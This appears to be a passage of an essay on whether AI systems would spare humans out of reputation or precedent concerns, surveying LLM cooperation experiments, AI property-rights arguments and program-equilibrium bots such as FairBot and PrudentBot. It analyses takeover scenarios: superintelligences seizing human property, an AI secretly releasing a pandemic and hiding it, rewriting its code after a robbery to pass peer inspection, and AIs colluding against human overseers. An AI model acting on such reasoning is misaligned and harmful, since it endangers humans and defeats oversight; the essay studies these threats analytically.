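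Of the three models tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet reliably became more cooperative on average, though only three of its five runs succeeded. In the first generation, agents in those three runs gave away at least 50 per cent on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the runs that failed. GPT-4o's agents gave less over time, while Gemini 1.5 Flash improved only slightly. When donors could see only one round back, Claude's cooperation grew less and Gemini's gains vanished, which suggests that the longer record contributed to the increase. Vallinder and Hughes also raise the possibility that Claude tends to write a more generous strategy each time it revises one, whether or not generosity benefits the agent. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes a comparison group without selection to check for this kind of drift in its own experiment.

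More recent models are more calculating about reputation. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), only the donor and recipient see what the donor does, but the recipient can send a public message about it. Each agent was told to pursue its own long-term interest. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, never gave anything without gossip but gave in 69 to 100 per cent of rounds with it. When the game had a known end, they mostly refused to give even with gossip, as game theory predicts. Some of the simpler chat models kept giving when it no longer benefited them.

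This result is both encouraging and worrying for the humans in the bystander argument. Reasoning models behaved well because others would hear about it, and nobody had to give them a sense of honour. But they stopped as soon as behaving well no longer benefited them, so their good behaviour while others were listening was weak evidence of their character. However, Zhu and colleagues had told the agents to be selfish, so the result shows what these models can work out, not what they would choose to do without that instruction.

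The gossip was fairly hard to manipulate. Agents gave less and less to a player that always refused and stayed silent. When two players refused everyone, praised each other and slandered the rest, most models checked the messages against their own experience and ended up better off than the conspirators. In every case, though, the victim could complain to the whole group, whereas a superintelligence that killed its humans would have removed the witnesses with the most reason to speak.

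Other experiments find weaker effects. *SODE* (2026) reports that models cooperate more with strangers who have a high public score than with those who have a low one. But in *CoopEval* (2026), reputation sustained cooperation significantly less well than repeated play with the same partner. Models cooperated less with an agent that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Telling them more about a player's past partners did slightly more harm than good, the opposite of what Vallinder and Hughes saw with Claude.

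In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested how 21 models judge people who help or refuse to help others. Across 43,200 short scenarios, the models labelled the person who made that choice good or bad. All but one model generally judged it good to help someone with a good reputation and bad to refuse. The models disagreed about refusing someone with a bad reputation, but in most model families, newer and larger versions were more likely to excuse it. So language models, like the stable rules in the theory, increasingly consider the victim's reputation. An audience that judged this way might care a good deal about the humans' own record, though the study only covered how people treat other people.

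### Bystanders who follow the crowd

The study closest to a direct test is Chen's *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026). Chen put eight agents into two groups with meaningless names and had them divide points among themselves for ten rounds. She then wrote several different continuations into each agent's record. In one, a member of the agent's own group is caught cheating, though that member had not harmed the agent.

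The bystanders could divide ten points between the cheater and another agent or keep the points themselves. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models tested, they gave the cheater nothing. On 14 models, at least 96 per cent of agents also gave up a point to disavow the cheater publicly. In another continuation, two members of a group persecuted a third while another member looked on. The onlooker's reported attachment to the group fell by about half as much as the victim's.

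These reactions depended heavily on what the rest of the group did. When the others excused the cheater, the share of agents that paid to disavow it fell to 44 per cent on GPT-4.1, 42 per cent on GPT-4o and 8 per cent on o3. Chen found the same conformity in how agents shared points. Agents that had seen everyone share equally showed little or no favouritism, and agents that had seen their own group favour the other side did so too, on every model. She also ran the main tests on three Claude models. Two conformed in much the same way, while the third, Claude Opus 5.5, copied generosity to the other group but mostly did not copy favouritism toward its own.

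If superintelligent peers behaved this way, their reaction to a betrayal of humans would depend on how the AIs around them already treated humans. The first AI to betray its humans might face general outrage, which might be gone by the time a hundred had done the same. The three-type model leaves this out because each peer in it judges independently what a betrayal implies about the betrayer.

Chen's victims were also fellow agents of equal standing. Whether models would react as strongly on behalf of humans depends partly on whether they see humans as outsiders, and present models mostly do not seem to. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 64 agents in two groups chose how to split payoffs between pairs of recipients. The agents favoured their own group when both groups were AIs, but the bias disappeared when the experimenters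 told them the other group was human. It could return if the agents were unsure whether the humans were real. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which they apply only when they believe they are dealing with a human.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found a slight preference for other AIs. They showed 12 models a question along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time when the participants were unlabelled, 17.4 per cent when they were labelled as AIs, and 11.8 per cent when they were labelled as humans. The difference between the human and unlabelled rates was not statistically significant. The rate fell to 4.2 per cent when the seven belonged to an opposing group defined only by a colour, so the models discounted arbitrary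 outsiders far more than they discounted humans. Asking the models to reason first removed most of these differences.

Peers with a lasting norm of fairness to humans would resemble the audience that cares about humans for their own sake. But an AI that splits points fairly with a human might still deal with another AI that has cheated humans. The norm also comes from training, which future developers or the AIs themselves might change.

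### The missing experiment

None of these experiments has an AI decide how far to trust another AI after seeing it betray a human or a much weaker agent. Such an experiment may never have been published, although it would be fairly easy to run with current models.

In the first stage, one AI would make a deal with a partner that does its part first, and would then break its promise. Depending on the run, the partner would be a human, a much weaker model or an equally capable AI. In half the runs, the partner could fine the betrayer afterwards. The researchers would script the betrayal so that every observer saw the same broken promise for the same gain, and would include runs in which the AI kept its word. In the second stage, another AI would read the record and do business with the first, in some runs with the power to check its work and penalise it.

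*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), another experiment by the same Chen, measures trust by how much a model checks its teammates' work. The models play a survival game in which each check costs a coin and relying on a wrong answer can be fatal. When a teammate proved reliable, four of the six models checked roughly 60 to 85 per cent less than copies of themselves with no memory of earlier games. After the teammate failed, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro focused their checks on that teammate, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the whole team more. Those failures were mistakes that endangered the observer's own team, but the same measure would work for an observer that had lost nothing and had only read about a broken promise to someone else.

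The two readings of the bystander argument predict different results. An observer with the beliefs in the 20/50/30 example would lower its trust by 7.5 percentage points where it could retaliate, and by 20 points where it could not. An observer that thought of humans as hens would not lower its trust in either case if the AI betrayed a human, but might lower it sharply if the AI betrayed another AI that was equally unable to retaliate. Comparing observers' reactions to human victims and to weaker models would show whether the victim's weakness or its being human made the difference.

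The points would have to be worth something to the observer. In Chen's study of groups, a bare group label produced a median of about 6 points of favouritism out of 10 when agents lost nothing by giving, but only about 2 when they could keep the points. A model's opinion of a betrayer could therefore be a poor predictor of how many points it would give up to avoid one. Some observers should also see other AIs excuse the betrayal, since that changed behaviour so much in Chen's experiments. Developers train today's models to side with humans, so an observer might shun the betrayer for the humans' sake without expecting any danger to itself. Testing a model before and after that training would help separate the two motives.

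The results would still come from models far weaker than a superintelligence, so the trend across models would matter more than any single result. If models that were better at reasoning cared less about a betrayed human when they could protect themselves, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that AIs could rob humans and still trust one another. The bystander argument would have its first direct evidence if the most capable models remained as wary as the weaker ones, even with the power to retaliate and after training that gave them no special regard for humans.

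## Would AIs spare humans for fear of being next?

Suppose every AI already knows that a certain superintelligence is a selective keeper, which cheats only those who cannot check on it or retaliate. If it seized everything its humans owned, the others would learn nothing new about its character, so its reputation would not change. They might still want to prevent the seizure, because it would show that the strong can rob the weak and keep the proceeds, and an AI that is strong now may be weak in fifty years.

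An act sets a precedent when it changes what others expect to be permitted later, whatever it reveals about the actor's character. If the superintelligence rewrote its own goals the day after the robbery, its past conduct would be a poor guide to its future conduct, but other AIs would still have seen the robbery succeed. Precedent also matters when thousands of AIs rob humans together, perhaps by changing a law, and there is no single character to judge. Hobbes warned of this kind of effect when he wrote that a successful usurper teaches others to take the throne in the same way. A similar effect may explain why Chen's language models became far less likely to disavow a cheater after others had excused it.

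### From short people to retirees

The economist Robin Hanson described the fear of being next in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay about software copies of human minds, or uploads. He asks what would stop uploads from taking over by force, and compares them to short people, who could kill all the tall people tonight if they coordinated. But short people know that blond people might be the victims next week, "and who knows where it would all end?" In a footnote, he extends the argument to AIs capable of wanting to revolt.

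Hanson returned to the idea in 2009, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, a blog post answering readers who expected future robots to exterminate humans. He asks why everyone else doesn't agree to get rid of retirees, who no longer work. Agreeing on a victim takes effort, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. Once people had done it, they could more easily agree on another small group, and each of them would have more reason to fear being in it. Retirees also live among everyone else, so they would hear of the plan early and could suggest other victims, and their friends and business partners would suffer from their loss.

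Hanson pictures humans as the retirees of a robot economy. He sees no more reason for robots to exterminate them than for people today to exterminate everyone over 100, provided the robots gain power gradually and peacefully and keep the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves.

Retirees are an unusually favourable example, though, because most workers expect to grow old and many have retired parents, whereas no robot will grow into a human. Hanson accepts that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and free people. One of his readers objected that genocide had hardly been rare in the past 200 years. In a later post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson recommends that humans and robots live intermingled, so that natural alliances include some of each, and that they settle disputes between the groups through the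 same institutions as disputes within them.

### Humans with nothing to sell

Assadi wants to give AIs the right to earn wages, own property and make contracts, so that they have a stake in the system that also protects humans. He refers readers to Hanson's 2009 writing on law. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, recommends similar rights for a different reason.

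Salib and Goldstein (2026) model humans and AIs as two players who can attack each other or trade. Attacking an unprepared opponent earns a player 5,000 and ends the game. Trading earns only 3 per round, but it adds up to more than the attack after 1,667 rounds. If trade can continue indefinitely, and each side expects the other to keep trading, neither has a reason to attack.

For this to work, humans must have something to sell. They could sell land and other resources for a while, but eventually they would have only their labour. Salib and Goldstein argue that human labour could keep its value even if AIs did every job better. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would take $500 worth of her time, so she gains by paying a slower accountant $300. In the same way, an AI short of computer chips might pay humans to look after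 its servers, freeing the chips for something it values more. An AI short of energy would not, because humans need energy too. It would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

In AXRP's *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Filan adds that the wages might be too low to live on, or that explaining a job to a human might take more effort than doing it. Salib agrees that either could happen. He also says that if both sides could foresee when trade would stop being worthwhile, they would probably fight now instead of waiting.

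Assadi's argument would apply even if AIs employed no humans. He tells Filan that humans could be pure rentiers, living on income from land, companies and other investments while AIs did all the work. AIs would leave that property alone because seizing it would make their own less secure. If this is right, humans would be better protected than if AIs cared only about their reputation. A superintelligence that cared only about looking trustworthy might keep a few thousand people alive in a sealed habitat, but one that feared setting a precedent for seizure would have to let humans keep their property.

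### Alaska, War Communism and the obsolete AIs

Assadi asks why the rest of the United States does not rob Alaska, whose property is worth roughly $1 trillion even without the federal government's share. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide the money, about $3,000 per person. Alaska could not win a war against them. Assadi accepts that concern for Alaskans is part of the reason nobody tries this, but he thinks the main reason is that everyone else would wonder whose property was next. People who expect to lose what they own also have less reason to work and invest, so the robbers would find less to buy.

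His evidence for the economic damage is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. The government took over industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and abolished private trade. By Assadi's figures, industrial output fell by 80 per cent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, while Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 per cent of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the policy probably did not cause all of this damage. A bigger problem for the comparison is that the Bolsheviks robbed the people who grew the food and ran the factories. AIs that robbed idle humans would lose no human output, so they would suffer this kind of damage only if the robbery frightened the AIs that did the work.

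Assadi imagines an economy where humans have become useless and there are three grades of AI, from A, the weakest, to C, the most capable. Filan suggests that the A AIs would be safe as long as they did something useful. Assadi replies that they will probably become obsolete too, and will live on their savings as the humans did. If AIs already routinely rob anyone who no longer works, the A AIs will be next. They therefore have a reason to defend human property while they still have influence, and so do the B AIs if they expect better models to replace them.

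The C AIs might never become obsolete, but Assadi thinks the weaker AIs could deter them by refusing to work. In Filan's version of the example, the best AIs do 60 per cent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 per cent and humans do none. Weaker AIs that had just watched humans lose everything would doubt they could keep their own pay, so they might stop working or demand higher wages.

Filan objects that the best AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. A state that conquered Alaska could not fill it with copies of its own citizens, so conquest may tempt AIs more than it tempts people. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs could wreck their own data centre before anyone captured it, since computers are much easier to ruin than land. Filan thinks owners might protect computers better as the computers became more valuable, and Assadi accepts that this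 is an open question. Assadi also suggests that small models may always be best for simple, repetitive jobs, in which case the victors would only have to build more of them.

### When would robbing humans pay?

Suppose AIs are considering whether to seize all human property. One group of them already owns 30 units of property and would get 4 more from the seizure. If taking part made the group 10 percentage points more likely to lose its own holdings later, its expected loss would be 3 units, so it would still gain. If the increase were 20 points, its expected loss would be 6 units, and it would do better to leave humans alone. The gain and the expected loss are equal when the increase is 4/30, or about 13 percentage points.

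The three grades of AI would probably answer differently. Say that each grade owns 30 units and would gain 4 from the seizure. The A AIs expect to be obsolete soon and think the seizure would make them 25 points more likely to lose everything, an expected loss of 7.5 units. The C AIs put their own increase at only 2 points, an expected loss of 0.6 units. If the C AIs are strong enough to act alone, the A AIs' fear matters only if the A AIs can make them poorer. A strike that lowered the value of the C AIs' holdings by 10 per cent would bring their total expected loss to 3.6 units, still less than the 4 they would gain. A 15 per cent drop would bring it to 5.1 units, which is more than they would gain.

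The deterrent is weaker when the danger is further off. Suppose an AI does not expect to be in danger for fifty years, and values property it will hold then half as much as property it could have now. The seizure would have to raise its chance of losing its holdings by about 27 percentage points to deter it.

The calculation also depends on how rich the AIs already are. At first, humans would own almost everything. A group of AIs that had 2 units and a chance of taking 40 would come out ahead even if it were certain to lose its original 2 later. If it had 300 units and could take only 4, an increase of 1.3 percentage points in its risk of losing its property later would be enough to deter it. Fear of being next therefore protects humans best when they own a small part of a very large economy. For that to happen, AIs would have to become rich before they became strong enough to take what they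 wanted. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property anyway, through wages and investment. When Yudkowsky and Soares make their comparison with a city that legally belongs to its mice, they have in mind a world where humans still own most of the property.

An increase of 13 points is plausible only if AIs expect to become obsolete, come in many grades, and see no obvious reason to treat humans as a special case.

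### How long would AIs stay afraid?

Filan thinks AIs may eventually make every improvement that each atom of matter allows, after which they would no longer become obsolete. The last generation would then have no successors to fear, so the generation before it would expect to lose its property whether or not it had spared humans. That generation would therefore have no reason to spare them, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier generation. Cooperation breaks down in the same way in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round.

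Assadi replies that AIs could become obsolete even if engineering stopped improving, because tastes change. The AIs that were best at making Silly Bandz, rubber wristbands popular when he was 12, might not be the best at making slap bracelets. He admits this is speculative. A better answer may be that the unravelling only starts if AIs can foresee the end. Salib similarly says that if trade between humans and AIs were to end in two million years, that might not affect anyone's decisions now.

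Upgrades could also keep AIs from becoming obsolete. Assadi asks why humans could not be upgraded too. Filan suspects that AIs would be easier to improve, since engineers could design them with upgrades in mind, whereas the human brain did not evolve to be upgraded. If he is right, AIs might expect to work forever and think that only humans would retire permanently.

It is also uncertain whether there would be many grades of AI. Assadi puts the risk of human extinction, enslavement or something similar at about 5 to 10 per cent even if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they do not. He thinks much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, that rapidly outgrows the rest of the economy and no longer depends on it. Such an AI would have no reason to worry about a strike.

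### Where would AIs draw the line?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to respect only one another's property. They point out that humans did not respect the property rights of dodos or, until fairly recently, of people from other cultures. The second example is more worrying for Assadi, because those people could trade and make treaties. There is little sign that the removal of the Cherokees made white Americans fear for their own farms.

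Assadi describes secure property as a focal point, an arrangement people keep to because each expects the others to do the same. AIs could switch to a rule that secures only AIs' property, but each would have to expect the others to adopt that rule and keep to it. He doubts that a conflict would naturally divide humans from AIs. If AIs develop gradually, many kinds will work in the same organisations as humans, and disputes may set one mixed coalition against another. He adds that denying AIs any rights would make the boundary between humans and AIs more obvious, citing slave revolts that ended in indiscriminate massacres of free people.

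This argument is more convincing about wars than about laws. AIs could stop enforcing humans' claims without fighting them. If humans lived on investments, AIs could transfer the humans' shares to new owners overnight without closing any factories. Getting rid of human workers, by contrast, would disrupt every business that employed them. Mixed organisations would therefore protect people with jobs better than people who only owned shares, and the humans Assadi describes might only own shares.

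A stronger reply is that AIs that robbed humans might not know which rule they were setting. If humans were the only useless party, robbing them would fit both a rule that only AIs can own property and a rule that only the useful can. The second rule would threaten any AI that expected to become obsolete. Suppose an A AI thinks there is a one-in-four chance that later AIs will follow the second rule, and a 60 per cent chance that it would lose its holdings if they did. The seizure then makes it 15 percentage points more likely to lose them, which is just enough to deter it in the earlier example. So Assadi can accept that the rule would probably exclude only humans, as long as AIs could not be sure of that.

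AIs could try to remove the doubt by permanently binding themselves to respect one another's property. They might share their code, or two AIs might together create a third, called a treaty AI, to carry out their agreement. Assadi doubts that either method would make such promises completely reliable.

### Pigs and ice cream

Filan points out that, by Assadi's logic, people should stop killing pigs in case AIs later treat humans the same way, yet they have not stopped. Assadi says he may go back to being a vegetarian, but argues that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs will know from the start that other AIs will come after them.

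But Filan believes that most people who work on AI risk, the people most likely to have considered the idea, still eat meat. They may doubt that an AI would care how humans treated pigs. The C AIs might likewise doubt that their successors would care how they had treated humans.

AIs might also respect the rights only of those who can take part in forms of cooperation too advanced for humans, which Filan expects AIs to develop. Assadi replies with the example of an ice cream seller, whom Amazon leaves alone. He thinks people keep the property rights they can understand, as long as they started out in the same legal system as their stronger neighbours.

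The comparison leaves out courts and police. If Amazon's managers sent someone to empty the seller's freezer, a court would side with the seller, and Amazon can't abolish the court. AIs strong enough to rob all humans might control any courts and police that existed. Alaska is a better test of the argument, because the other 49 states could change the law. But Alaskans are fellow citizens with the same abilities as everyone else.

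Filan concedes that further leaps in cooperation might help Assadi's case. AIs that had made one leap would still have to worry about AIs that made the next. They would feel safe only if they believed no more leaps were possible, and even then they might need the work of AIs left behind.

### Breaking the rule without a precedent

Fear of setting a precedent for robbing humans can restrain AIs only until one of them does it. Filan imagines a case where robbing humans is never quite rational, but each AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of doing it anyway. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the probability that at least one robs humans is about 63 per cent. The others would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, but thinks AIs might police one another to protect the system. If they punished the first robber quickly, they would set a precedent against robbing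 humans.

An AI might also hide what it had done. In a comment on *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post that makes a related case for giving AIs legal rights, one reader imagines an AI that could double its wealth if certain humans fell ill and died. It secretly releases a pandemic, accepting a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. If other AIs thought the outbreak was natural, they would have no reason to worry about their own property, since AIs do not catch diseases.

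Humans might also lose their property slowly and legally. Assadi thinks that after some future conflict they could end up with some property, but less than they were supposed to have. AIs that expected to retire would have good reason to oppose a heavy tax on everyone who lived off investments, but much less reason to oppose one on food, which AIs won't need to buy.

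## If AIs can read each other's code, does past conduct still matter?

Hiding a robbery protects an AI from its peers' distrust only if they have to judge it by what they have seen it do. They might have a better method in mutual inspection, where two AIs examine each other's code, weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or reasoning to predict behaviour directly. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might then not need to guess whether another AI will steal from it.

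Suppose a peer knows everything about how a superintelligence decides, including what it remembers, and can work out what it would do in any situation. Call this knowledge *D*, the superintelligence's record *H*, and some future act, such as keeping a bargain, *A*. Then

P(*A* | *D*, *H*) = P(*A* | *D*).

Once the peer knows *D*, learning *H* does not change the probability it gives to *A*. Similarly, someone who knows exactly how a die is loaded learns nothing about the next throw from the results of the last hundred.

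In the 20/50/30 mix of general keepers, selective keepers and opportunists, a strong peer that saw a superintelligence betray humans lowered its trust in it from 70 to 62.5 per cent. A peer that could inspect the superintelligence's code would trust a selective keeper 100 per cent and an opportunist not at all, whether or not humans had been harmed, so the betrayal would no longer reduce its trust. The programs discussed below inspect one another perfectly, but how well real AIs could do so is an open question.

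### Trustworthiness that shows

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that self-interested agents have a reason to be trustworthy if others can see what they are like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that an agent is fully transparent, in Gauthier's sense, if its intentions are completely visible. Humans are not transparent, but they predict one another well enough to count as at least "translucent". According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier's main claim is that it is rational to become disposed to act morally toward others with the same disposition, because no practical alternative would serve an agent better in its dealings with them.

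An agent can gain from being trustworthy even if others sometimes misjudge it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners serve two years each if both stay silent and three each if both inform. If only one informs, he serves one year and his partner serves four. Suppose a prisoner's partner stays silent only if she judges him trustworthy, and her judgement is right with probability *q*. If he is trustworthy and stays silent, he can expect to serve 2*q* + 4(1 − *q*) years. If he is a cheat and informs, he can expect to serve 3*q* + (1 − *q*). Being trustworthy is better for him when *q* is above three-quarters. His partner needs no record of his past conduct, so this works even if they have never met before and will never meet again.

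Simulations give similar results. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, had programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma with varying amounts of information about each other. With more transparency, more cooperation could last in equilibrium, and more emerged when the more successful programs multiplied. Duclaux and colleagues see this partly as a warning, since AIs that cooperate with one another may be colluding against the humans who oversee them.

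### Programs that compare their code

Game theorists have studied perfect inspection by replacing the two prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma with computer programs. Each player submits a program, which can read the other program's source code before choosing to cooperate (stay silent) or defect (inform). The game is played only once, so nobody can retaliate later or build a reputation.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate and each player serves two years. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched serves at least three years, so neither player can gain by switching alone. Tennenholtz calls such an outcome a program equilibrium, meaning a stable outcome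 in a game where players submit programs that can read each other's source code.

Later writers named this program CliqueBot. It never cooperates with a program that defects against it, but it also defects if the other program's text has even one extra space. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls it "a poor citizen" because it defects against programs that behave exactly as it does but are written differently. Two superintelligences built by different companies would almost certainly have different code, so they would need a test based on behaviour.

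### How FairBot escapes the circle

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot looks for the proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also be used to prove facts about programs. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

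Barasz and colleagues use Löb's theorem, a result in logic, to show that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is less obvious because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it looks as if both could search forever for a proof, or give up and defect.

□φ means "Peano arithmetic can prove φ". By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic can prove □φ → φ, it can prove φ. In words, if it can prove that φ is true if φ is provable in Peano arithmetic, then it can prove φ.

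The proof of the theorem uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself: "If *L* is provable, then φ." Suppose *L* is provable. Arithmetic can then also prove that *L* is provable, since it can check the proof, and from these two results it can prove φ. By the theorem's premise, φ is then true. This reasoning shows that if *L* is provable, then φ, which is *L* itself, so it amounts to a proof of *L*. Since *L* is therefore provable, φ follows.

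Take two FairBots written in different programming languages. Let *A* now stand for "the first cooperates with the second" and *B* for "the second cooperates with the first". Peano arithmetic can prove each of these lines:

1. □*A* → *B*, because the second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the first will.
2. □*B* → *A*, for the same reason in reverse.
3. □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*), because a proof of both statements contains a proof of each.
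4. *A* and *B*, by Löb's theorem applied to line 3.

Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate. This result depends on the programs looking for proof of cooperation. If each program instead cooperated unless it could prove that the other would defect, the same argument would show that both defect.

These FairBots can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer could do. Versions that search only proofs up to a fixed length also cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have checked the theory of such programs in the proof-checking language Lean.

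### PrudentBot and the defenceless

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, because FairBot could defect and serve one year instead of two. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

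CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes because nobody can prove that DefectBot will cooperate. To establish this, PrudentBot needs the additional axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since a contradiction in arithmetic would make everything provable, including that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot passes its own second test for the same reason. The first test is as circular as FairBot's, and Löb's theorem resolves it in the same way. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a family of such programs, any two of which cooperate.

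AIs that can read each other's code are the hardest case for the bystander argument. FairBot can read PrudentBot's code and see that it would betray CooperateBot. FairBot cooperates anyway, because its test covers only how PrudentBot will treat FairBot. PrudentBot gains a year whenever it meets CooperateBot and loses nothing with anyone else, without deceiving anyone or hiding the betrayal.

Philosophers had already found a similar pair of programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how Peter Danielson wrote programs to approximate Gauthier's trustworthy agent and a rival strategy called reciprocal cooperation. Both cooperated with their own kind and with each other. Gauthier's agent also cooperated with unconditional cooperators, but the reciprocal cooperator exploited them and scored higher.

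Another theorem in Barasz and colleagues' paper is slightly more encouraging. It covers programs that act only on what they can prove about how an opponent will treat them. Any such program that provably cooperates with FairBot must also cooperate with CooperateBot, since both opponents provably cooperate with it and it has no other way to tell them apart. PrudentBot can exploit CooperateBot only because it also checks how its opponent would treat a third party. So a program that used the same kind of check to protect CooperateBot would be no more complicated.

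### Are humans CooperateBots?

Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold would rather stay at home than infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it almost certainly will not. Formally, she and the virus are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the virus is a CooperateBot. Nobody thinks she should infect her friends to repay the virus for not mutating. Barasz and colleagues add that if the virus could predict what she would do and mutate accordingly, she might well negotiate with it.

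Humans can negotiate, and they do not cooperate with everyone. They would shut down a young AI that announced it would kill them. But to bargain with a superintelligence, they must be able to tell an AI that will keep its promise from one that only seems like it will. Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial transparency makes this precise. In it, a program receives only a set of probabilities for what its opponent's code might be. If an honest AI and a treacherous one give humans the same probabilities, humans must treat the two alike. They can release both, as CooperateBot would, or neither, as DefectBot would.

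Yudkowsky and Soares see the problem the same way. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, they imagine a superintelligence looking back on the people who released it and concluding that those people would have released any AI, whether or not it was going to help them. If so, its freedom did not depend on being the kind of AI that keeps its word, because they would have released it even if it had been lying.

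PrudentBot might cooperate with humans who could recognise DefectBot, since they would pass its second test. That test is crude, though. A more sophisticated program would check whether humans could distinguish it from a copy that would betray them. If they could not, it could safely betray them. Humans are therefore CooperateBots only toward AIs they cannot read. They might read a simple AI well enough to make an honest bargain with it, but still be defenceless against the superintelligence it later becomes.

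### A program that protects CooperateBot

Peers that can read code could still object to how a superintelligence treats the defenceless. Consider a program, here called GuardBot, that cooperates only if it can prove two things about its opponent: that the opponent will cooperate with GuardBot, and that it would cooperate with CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues do not discuss this program, but their methods show what it would do. If *G* is GuardBot, *CB* is CooperateBot and *X*(*Y*) means "*X* cooperates with *Y*", the rule is

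*G*(*X*) ↔ □*X*(*G*) and □*X*(*CB*).

GuardBot cooperates with CooperateBot, because CooperateBot cooperates with everyone and so passes both tests. GuardBot's cooperation here is easy to prove, so a second GuardBot also passes the test about CooperateBot. Two GuardBots therefore cooperate if and only if their cooperation is provable, *G*(*G*) ↔ □*G*(*G*), and by Löb's theorem they cooperate.

FairBot also provably cooperates with CooperateBot, so GuardBot will cooperate with FairBot if it can prove that FairBot will cooperate in return. FairBot will cooperate with GuardBot on the same condition. This is the same circular dependence as between two FairBots, and they cooperate.

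PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so as long as arithmetic proves only true statements, there is no proof that PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot. GuardBot therefore defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot then cannot prove that GuardBot will cooperate with it, so it defects as well.

The table shows how many years the player using the program on the left serves against each opponent.

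| | FairBot | PrudentBot | GuardBot | CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| GuardBot | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

GuardBot objects to PrudentBot's policy, meaning what PrudentBot would do in each situation, so it doesn't matter whether PrudentBot has ever met CooperateBot. AIs that can read each other's code don't need past conduct as evidence of how another AI would act, but they can also judge that AI for what it would do in situations it has never faced.

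In some ways, humans would be safer if AIs judged each other by their code rather than their past conduct. An AI that planned to look after its humans for a century and then get rid of them would have a spotless record until then, but a peer that read its code could see the plan on the first day. The code would also reveal that an AI was willing to release a pandemic, even if nobody ever traced the outbreak. An AI that wanted GuardBot's cooperation would have to become a program that spares the defenceless even when nobody is watching.

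But GuardBot judges only an AI's current code. A superintelligence could rob its humans, replace its own code with FairBot's, and then pass both tests. Peers could prevent this by inspecting it before it could rob anyone, or by refusing any AI that had robbed the defenceless in an earlier version. Past conduct would then matter even to peers with perfect inspection. It wouldn't help them predict what the AI would do next, but punishing it would discourage other AIs from trying the same trick.

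### Why would an AI run GuardBot?

Barasz and colleagues point out that a program can reward or punish others for any feature of their code. One of their examples is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. They do not expect anything like TrollBot to arise naturally. GuardBot may be just as unlikely unless AIs have a reason to adopt it.

Suppose an AI must choose one program for all its dealings and meets opponents at random. A share *c* of them are CooperateBots, *p* are PrudentBots, *g* are GuardBots and the rest are FairBots. According to the table, the AI would serve an average of 2 years with FairBot, 2 + *g* − *c* with PrudentBot, and 2 + *p* with GuardBot.

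PrudentBot does worse than FairBot if GuardBots outnumber CooperateBots. If 10 per cent of an AI's dealings were with humans and 20 per cent with GuardBots, it would lose an average of a tenth of a year per dealing by exploiting the humans. So a minority of GuardBots could protect a smaller minority of humans. But this assumes every dealing has the same stakes, as in the table. If an AI gained ten times as much from betraying a human as it lost when a GuardBot refused it, GuardBots would have to be more than ten times as common as humans to protect them, which is impossible if humans make up 10 per cent of dealings.

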